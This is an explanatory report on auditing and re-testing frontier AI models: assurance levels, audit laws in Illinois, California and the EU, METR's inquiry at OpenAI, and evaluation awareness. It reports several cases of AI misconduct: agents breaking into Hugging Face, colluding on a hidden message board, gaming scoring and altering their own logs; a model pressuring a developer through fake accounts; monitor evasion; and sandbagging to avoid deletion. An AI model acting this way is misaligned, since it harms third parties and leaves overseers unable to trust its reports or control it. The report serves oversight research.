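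| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Records that reveal tampering; short-notice inspections of premises; several independent teams | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an auditor could run its own hacking tests and might find that 19 percent is too low, but it would probably not learn about the nine discarded runs. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and examines a sample of its logs, so it has a fair chance of noticing that the company picked a favorable result. If the company had deleted the other runs and altered its computing records, an auditor would be likely to discover this only at the two higher levels.

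Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 the best of current practice and expected AAL-2 to be possible by mid-2026. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible, but thought large investments might make both possible during 2027. AAL-4 is meant for cases like an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would assume that the other might cheat.

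The table's list of what each level can miss is based on expert judgment, not on trials in which auditors searched for planted errors. Brundage and colleagues also consider the costs very uncertain, and several of them work for organizations that evaluate AI models and could gain from more demand for audits. Even so, the levels help a reader interpret an audit. For example, "We found no evidence of dangerous hacking ability" means much less after three weeks of outside testing than after a year with full access to the logs.

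An accurate audit of one model can also give a misleading picture of the company. A developer might protect its public chatbot well while its own staff use a more capable model with fewer controls. Or it might guard the chatbot against misuse but leave the model's weights easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models.

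### Audits under American state law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, relies mainly on disclosure. It requires major AI companies to publish their safety protocols and protects employees who report problems (Nolan, 2025, *California governor signs landmark AI safety law*). Companies must also report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. But neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley (2026).

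Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits of large AI developers. Its governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire a third party each year to audit its compliance with the law's safety framework requirements. A safety framework is the developer's written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit requirement applies to developers with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

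Under the Senate's version of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but the payment must not depend on the audit's results. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety and can see all "reasonably necessary" materials, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

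Under the same version, the auditor reports any material departures from the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may redact their copy too, for example to protect trade secrets or public safety.

The Illinois audit mainly checks procedure. An auditor could find that the company never ran a test it had promised in its framework, or that its published score does not match its logs. The bill does not require the auditor to rerun any tests. A developer could also comply fully with a framework whose tests are too easy, just as a laboratory can follow Good Laboratory Practice while using too few rats.

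The fines are small for companies of this size and add little deterrence. Latham & Watkins give the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Suppose a false report lets a developer avoid a delay that would cost $50 million. Under the deterrence condition that applies to any misreporting company, a $1 million fine makes honesty more profitable only if the chance of detection is above 50/(50 + 1), or 98 percent. Damage to the company's reputation would lower that threshold, perhaps by a lot.

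California followed in September 2026 with two laws about the auditors. SB 813 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to develop criteria by January 1, 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must also set procedures for suspending them. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire one, and a company that does may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court can consider that an audit took place but need not treat it as conclusive.

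The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors by January 1, 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of compliance with state AI law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) explains that auditors will pay an annual fee and that the public will be able to report misconduct. An earlier version would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so an auditor can still conduct the audit hoping to be hired afterward.

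The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) cites the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. Illinois will need its first auditors a year before California's register has to open.

### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission can use its own evaluators instead of relying on an auditor hired by the developer. On August 2, 2026, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The office can demand documents, request access to models and order corrective action, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

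For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine of 3 percent is €600 million. If a false report saved the company €50 million, that fine would make honest reporting more profitable whenever the chance of detection was above 50/(50 + 600), or about 8 percent. But the Commission may impose a much smaller fine, and it still has to find the false report.

The Office first requests documents from the company. If the information it has gathered is insufficient, it can evaluate the model for compliance. It can also investigate a risk to the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the Office to request access to the model, including its source code, through an online connection or other technical means. Before requesting access, the Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal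 testing and safeguards.

A separate regulation setting out the detailed procedure took effect on August 10, according to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. It covers how companies must provide access, how the Commission selects outside experts and how it protects confidential information. The draft covered access to model weights and the computers that host the model, according to the law firm CMS.

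The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that companies whose models pose systemic risks had to answer additional questions about their duties. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative and the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready. The Office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers, which could matter as much as the requests for information. In Greece, the head of the statistical service alerted Eurostat to political interference that official documents had not revealed.

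Staffing limits how often the Commission can use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A study by the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). If a thorough evaluation took eight people three months, 36 people could complete at most 18 a year, even if they did nothing else.

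| Regime | What it provides | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety protocols and incident reports | Nobody, because it requires no audit | Nobody |
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit from 2028 | The developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Standards and a register for auditors | The company that wants an audit | Usually that company |
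| EU AI Act | Requests for documents, and evaluations if the Commission decides on one | The Commission | The Commission, for its own staff and scientific panel |

### METR's six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models. OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study what the agents had done, two from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and the terms of their access.

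The visit was supposed to last two days, but the researchers spent six days at OpenAI because the company invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze this material.

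The researchers found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, had communicated on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Many had been given tasks they could not complete by the permitted method, and they spent much of their effort looking for ways to cheat.

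METR also checked whether it had the full record. For the first two visits, it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI ran a simpler and broader search and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. The researchers picked 100 messages at random from the message board and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so the researchers estimated that they could see a little over 90 percent of what agents did there.

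The tracing exercise was a good test for missing records because it compared one source with another. But OpenAI supplied both sources, so the comparison could not rule out that OpenAI had removed the same events from each. METR reports no sign of such removal, and OpenAI's willingness to hand over more data is evidence against it.

In at least 7 percent of the transcripts, the agents had tampered with the log so that it showed a different action from the one they took. The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. METR could not rule out more successful tampering, partly because agents had gained control of some of OpenAI's systems by July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the message board. An auditor who asks an AI developer for raw logs therefore has to consider whether the model could have altered them, as well as whether the company did.

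The researchers could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. They delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The model made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for an early chart, and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's action was plainly malicious and deceptive. METR found no evidence that the model had lied, but was not confident of noticing if it had. Having another developer's model do part of the analysis would have been a useful check, if OpenAI had allowed its data to go to a competitor.

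The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events from June 26 to July 13. The investigation did not cover whether the behavior was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced it, whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, or whether the company's planned remedies would work. The researchers could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, and could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

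OpenAI could also redact any nonpublic information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30. METR negotiated a useful safeguard, a statement at the top of the report on whether OpenAI removed anything important without an acknowledgment in the text. According to the statement, OpenAI did not. One reader, in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, still called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access and editorial independence that American air-crash investigators have.

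METR also relies on good relationships with developers, and it did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future. It says this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its conclusions. Although it refused a fee, it was not fully independent, because it still needed OpenAI's permission to do the work.

The inquiry does not match any single assurance level, because its length was typical of AAL-1 or less but the transcripts and interviews gave it some of the access of AAL-2. It produced strong evidence about what the agents did during a few days in July, but very little about the safety of OpenAI as a company. It also responded to an incident that Hugging Face could see for itself, and a developer has less reason to invite outside investigators when nobody outside the company knows that something went wrong. The Decoder's *After Hugging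 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that, shortly after the break-in became public, METR urged companies to keep systematic logs of such incidents and let independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones.

### Too few auditors, and models that change too fast

A common objection to mandatory audits is that hardly anyone can carry them out. The Frontier Model Forum says that few organizations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and that the lack of technical standards makes their results hard to compare. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1405*, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a similar concern about the bill, arguing that AI auditing was still developing and that audits were costly.

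Few people are needed, because few companies train frontier models. If ten companies each needed six auditors for four months a year, 20 people working full time could do the job. It is harder to find 20 people who understand AI testing, biology, computer security and corporate decision-making and who do not already work for a developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists for each part and that a new body could accredit them. Cost is a weaker objection, because a $1 million audit would take 0.2 percent of the revenue of a company just large enough for the Illinois law to cover it.

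The speed of change is a more serious problem. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because a developer can change a model's instructions or tools at any time. They recommend yearly or half-yearly reviews of things that change slowly, such as who can approve a release. A new model or a serious incident should trigger an extra review, and automatic monitoring should track everyday changes to the models in use. Each finding should lapse when the conditions it depended on no longer hold.

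The yearly Illinois audit suits practices that change slowly. It can show whether a company keeps its logs and follows its release rules, but the company may have replaced its model several times before the next audit.

### Auditors who depend on the developer

Illinois lets AI developers choose and pay their own auditors. This was one of the main weaknesses of Gujarat's old system, in which auditors chosen and paid by plants often reported false compliance. Illinois bans making auditors' pay depend on their findings, which removes the most direct incentive to misreport, but auditors know that a developer can still hire someone more lenient the following year. A state could prevent this by assigning the auditors itself and paying them from a common fund.

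Brundage and colleagues want companies to disclose their financial relationships with auditors, and they want waiting periods before people move between the two. They require auditors to be paid by a source other than the audited company, but only at AAL-3 and above. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modeled on the one that oversees American financial auditors. Without something like it, a regulator will be able to learn from California's register who the auditors are, but not how accurate their past reports were.

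The European Commission avoids this conflict by appointing its own evaluators. It requires the experts on its scientific panel to be independent of AI companies and pays them under its own rules. But it will have to recruit them from the same small pool of people, many of whom could earn more at a developer.

### How far managed access helps

Developers have good reasons to protect what a reviewer would see. Training records could help a competitor copy their methods, and test transcripts about biological weapons could help a terrorist. Managed access already lets chemical weapons inspectors take samples at a chemical plant without learning how it makes its products.

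Reviewers at an AI company can read sensitive files on the premises, use monitored computers that the developer supplies, and divide the work so that none of them sees everything. Companies planning a merger use similar arrangements to examine each other's confidential data. Software can also let an auditor test a model without the auditor seeing the model or the developer seeing the tests. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, which develops such software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

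Managed access works best when the question is narrow. The chemical inspectors' instrument only has to check for substances on a list. Similarly, an AI reviewer can ask whether all ten runs of the hacking test appear in the logs, and a program could answer without showing anyone the transcripts. There is no such list for deciding whether the company overlooked a serious danger, so the reviewer has to read widely and follow up on things that look odd, which exposes more of the company's secrets.

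Limits on note-taking and copying also make it hard for a second reviewer to check the first one's work, which requires seeing the same evidence. The developer could keep a sealed copy of everything the reviewer examined, as a laboratory can store half of a sample in case of a dispute. The Senate's version of the Illinois bill requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report, but not the logs behind it, for five years after they retire the model.

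Managed access therefore answers most of the objection about secrecy and much of the one about security. It does not settle who chooses the records. OpenAI protected its secrets throughout METR's inquiry, but METR got a nearly complete set of transcripts only because OpenAI agreed to two more visits. A reviewer with a legal right to choose the records and return for more would not have needed that agreement.

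## Re-testing AI models independently

An auditor in Illinois can check a developer's records without running its model, but checking whether a reported score is right requires running the test again. The developer that reported a score of 19 percent on 200 hacking tasks was just under its own limit of 20 percent. Once it sells the model, anyone with an account can try the same tasks on it.

### What outsiders can reach

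An outsider with an ordinary account can measure how often a released model answers correctly, refuses a request or completes a coding task. Hacking ability is harder to measure this way, because the developer's safeguards can change which model answers. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safeguards passed requests on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but a hacking test may consist almost entirely of such requests.

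Suppose a new model solves 60 percent of a set of tasks, the older one solves 30 percent, and the safeguards divert 80 percent of the tasks to the older model. An outsider would measure 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 30 = 36 percent and might attribute that score to the new model. Testing the new model alone requires a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic sells one called Mythos, but organizations have to apply for it. The developer alone controls access to versions it has not released.

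Outsiders also need the developer's help to see a model's reasoning, the text that many models write before they answer or act. Developers often withhold this text or provide only a summary. For *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) had the full reasoning of Anthropic's models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. *Propensity Inference* (2026) studied whether models mentioned being tested, but could do so only for models whose reasoning was consistently available. Without the reasoning, an evaluator can see that a model refused a task but not whether it thought the task was a test.

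Developers can withdraw this help. In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time the company had bypassed AISI. AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its November release, but only because Anthropic chose to provide it.

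Companies' written safety frameworks give outsiders little to rely on. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of them against 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent, with a median of 18. For risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17 percent, and a company that matched the best framework on every criterion would have reached only 39 percent.

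Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", even about pausing development. To replicate a company's results, testers need firmer promises, such as access to the exact version that the company tested. The scores measure only what companies have written down. Anthropic, for example, had the highest score and later skipped AISI's test.

### Matching the two tests

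Suppose an outsider gives the model the same 200 hacking tasks and finds that it solves 24 percent of them instead of 19. The outsider first has to check that the two tests used the same model version, settings, tools, number of attempts and grading.

A product name is not enough to identify a version. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview around its launch in April 2026 and tested a newer version under the same name a month later. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the newer version completed a simulated attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts. If the older version had also made ten attempts and failed them all, and the two versions were equally able, all three successes would still come from the newer one about one time in ten, so the result suggests an improvement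 but does not prove one.

The number of attempts can matter as much as the version. Suppose the developer's model always solves 10 of the 200 tasks, solves another 56 half the time and never solves the rest. With one attempt per task, it solves 38 on average, or 19 percent. If the outsider allows ten attempts per task and counts a task as solved when any attempt succeeds, the same model will solve nearly all of the 56 and score 33 percent.

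Two testers can also count the same runs differently. In another AISI test, researchers asked models to escape from a simulated "sandbox", an environment that limits what a model can reach, without alerting a monitor watching their actions. Mythos 5.2 succeeded in 45 percent of the runs in which it tried, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research. But it refused to try in 64 percent of runs, and AISI left those out. Counting every run would lower its success rate to about 16 percent (0.36 × 45). The 45 percent figure is more useful for judging how well the model can evade a monitor, and the 16 percent figure for judging how often it did.

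Graders also have to look for cheating. A configuration error had made one of AISI's hacking tests impossible to solve, and during that test a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. AISI treats its counts of cheating as minimums because the program that searches the transcripts can miss cases.

If everything matches, the difference between 24 and 19 percent could still be due to chance. With 56 tasks that the model is equally likely to pass or fail, a single run has a standard deviation of √(56 × 0.25) = 3.7 tasks, or about 1.9 percentage points. The difference between two runs has an expanded uncertainty of about 5.3 points, so a gap of 5 points is not enough to contradict the developer. If both sides ran the test ten times and compared their averages, the expanded uncertainty would fall to about 1.7 points, and the same gap would be unlikely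 to be due to chance.

### Outside results and developers' claims

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created FrontierMath, tested o3 when OpenAI released it the following April and found that it solved about 10 percent. OpenAI had tested an earlier version with more computing time, and Epoch used a newer and larger set of problems. Both figures could therefore be honest, but customers could not buy the higher-scoring version.

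A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 also concerned which version the tester had. When Meta released the model in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a public leaderboard where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score put Llama 4 Maverick in second place. The announcement said the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", but Meta had released a different version for download. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected of developers. It published more than 2,000 of the comparisons and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked 32nd.

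Checking the votes for the experimental version would have revealed nothing wrong, because people really had preferred its answers. LMArena had to test the publicly available model instead, which was easy to obtain because anyone can download Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 variants on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. If all 27 were equally good and each score had a standard uncertainty of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

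Outside results have also agreed with developers' own findings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 says that METR's testing was consistent with the company's view that the model posed a low risk in automated AI research. AISI's finding that newer models are harder to monitor also fits developers' reports. Google DeepMind acknowledged a decline in monitorability for Gemini 4 Argon, and OpenAI reported one for GPT-6 Astra.

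People who agree on a measurement can still disagree about what to do about it. METR later estimated that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for this kind of risk. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) used METR's estimate to argue against that decision.

The most serious discrepancy of 2026 concerned a model's behavior. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, it judged that the model had behaved about as well in tests as Opus 4.8 and better than most earlier Claude models. AISI then gave the model a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual hacking safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting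 incident* (2026). In one case it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

AISI's exercise showed that Anthropic's tests had missed something important, but it did not repeat those tests, so it does not show that Anthropic misreported any figure. In September, after reviewing four other incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems, Anthropic conceded that its auditing before release had not warned it of misalignment this severe. The number of runs also mattered, because at a rate of nine in 43, a tester who made only ten runs would have had about a 10 percent chance of seeing no such behavior.

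### Two rivals test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran some of their own safety tests on each other's released models, and both published the results on August 27. Each company relaxed some safeguards so that the other could test the models themselves. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of questions in a test of factual accuracy. Its own o3 and o4-mini refused much less often but gave more false answers. The models had no web access, so their error rates in ordinary use may differ. Anthropic found that o3 behaved as well as or better than its own models in most tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests, including some about drugs and weapons.

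A rival company has the skill to run difficult tests and little reason to be lenient. But it may choose tests on which its own models do well, or soften its criticism because the other company will publish results too. Anthropic's praise for o3 and OpenAI's publication of its own models' errors suggest that neither company simply tried to make the other look bad. Each mostly ran its own tests, though, so they produced new information about the models but checked few of each other's published scores.

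### Models that recognize a test

A re-test can match the developer's test in every detail and still mislead if the model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or inferred, that it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 percent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The figure counts every run in which the model raised the possibility, whether or not it was convinced.

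Rates vary widely with the test and how they are measured. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* cites a rate of about 29 percent for Mythos Preview in Anthropic's main set of behavioral tests. The rate was highest in scenarios on topics such as resisting shutdown, where an honest result matters most. In a different kind of test, *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found rates below 5 percent in every condition for 11 of 15 models.

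A model can also recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time, up from 72 percent for its predecessor. Over the same period, the share of interactions in which the model disclosed its awareness fell from 11 to 2.3 percent. An evaluator who counted only these disclosures would have wrongly concluded that models were recognizing tests less often.

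Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six smaller models with public weights, comparing each model's internal activity on test questions and on real users' messages. Given one of each, their method could pick out the test question more than 70 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness of being tested, and the internal signal barely predicted which answers would. Test questions also differ from ordinary messages in style and subject, so some of the signal may reflect that difference rather than recognition of a test.

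A laboratory that gives test samples to its best analyst also performs differently in tests, and studies with disguised samples have measured the effect. But someone at the laboratory decides to do this, just as someone at Volkswagen wrote the software that recognized the emissions test, whereas an AI developer may not intend its model to behave differently in tests. Heidari and colleagues studied the Olmo models, whose makers publish copies from several stages of training. They found the internal distinction before any training to act as an assistant, and later training strengthened it. Penalties for fraud would therefore be misplaced in many cases, although a developer that knows about the problem can still be at fault for not reporting it.

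### Does recognition change behavior?

Some experiments show that recognizing a test can change a model's behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more requests and received inflated safety scores. Blatantly harmful requests may both look like tests and prompt refusals, which could explain the correlation. But that can't explain the result of Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), who directly altered models' internal signal for "this is a test" and found that the models' willingness to comply with harmful requests changed too.

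However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. Nayan and colleagues found that recognizing a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities, so a model may have one without the other. The effect of test awareness probably differs between models and kinds of test, and a high rate of awareness does not by itself show that a score is wrong.

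Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43 percent of transcripts, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. As cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company gave little or no indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

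Evaluators cannot solve the problem by using only the runs in which the model did not suspect a test. Suppose they make 200 runs and see no bad behavior. If every run counts, they can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of bad behavior is below about 1.5 percent. But if the model suspected a test in 96 percent of runs, only eight are left, and the true rate could be as high as 31 percent at the same confidence level. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess one frontier model's alignment because the model too often mentioned being tested.

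The same doubt applies to the newer Claude models, which behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers recreated the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether the models improved because of better training or because they recognized the test. A recreated incident may be especially easy to recognize, so good behavior in it is not strong evidence for either explanation.

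Bad behavior in a test is harder to dismiss. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but gave invalid grounds for this. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation.

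In tests of ability, such as hacking tasks, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because a model can fail on purpose but can't solve a hard problem by pretending. IAPS describes a model that worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion.

### Realistic tests and hidden ones

Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary work. Souly and colleagues simulated the daily work of a coding assistant inside an AI company, and the models they tested could not reliably tell the resulting transcripts from real ones. But this required a specially built environment, and developers may later train models on similar tasks.

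Realistic tests can also be dangerous. The internet connection in AISI's July exercise made it more like a real attack but also gave the model a way to reach real people. AISI no longer connects such tests to the internet by default. A test without internet access is safer, but it gives the model more clues that nothing in it is real.

An evaluator with access to a model's internal workings can try to suppress the signal for "this is a test". Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in the test as it did with real users. They knew what the hidden behavior was because they had trained the model to have it, but an evaluator of a commercial model does not know this in advance. Strong adjustments can also damage the model. At some settings, Heidari and colleagues got only empty answers from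 one of their models.

Monitoring ordinary use avoids the need to imitate it, but raises problems of privacy and scale. Customers' conversations can contain medical details or trade secrets, and most customers have not agreed to let an outside evaluator read them. The developer could run the evaluator's search program and release only the totals, but the evaluator would then have to trust the developer to run it on all the records.

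Anthropic's search for incidents in its own test and training records shows how large a review can be. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a relevant set, which the company found in August 2026 while preparing records for METR. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. The wider search found no other incidents as serious. At five minutes per flagged transcript, human reviewers would have needed about 770,000 hours, or roughly 400 working years. Using an AI model makes such a review practical, but somebody then has to check that model too.

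In an unannounced re-test, the evaluator hides its identity by opening an ordinary account, spreading the tasks over several weeks and mixing them with routine requests. The developer then cannot give the evaluator a better version of the model or looser limits than its customers get. The model may still recognize the tasks from their content. The most dangerous abilities are also difficult to test anonymously, since a developer may block an account for repeated questions about hacking, and a company that applies for access to Mythos has to identify itself.

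### The price of running a test again

Computing costs depend mainly on how long the tasks are. In 2025, Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard ran 21,730 attempts by AI agents, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000, or less than $2 per attempt.

Long tasks on a leading model cost much more. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose an outsider gives the model ten attempts at each of the 200 hacking tasks, and each attempt uses 2 million input tokens and 100,000 output tokens. An attempt then costs $16 + $4 = $20, and the whole test costs $40,000. At Fable 5's prices in June, it would have cost $50,000.

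Two people working on the test for three weeks at $3,000 each per week would add $18,000, for a total of $58,000. That is about a fifth of the lowest estimate for the most basic audit that Brundage and colleagues propose. This total assumes that the tasks already exist and that the developer provides the right version of the model. Building a new set of tasks realistic enough to pass for ordinary work would cost extra, and the evaluator might have to replace them once models learned to recognize them.
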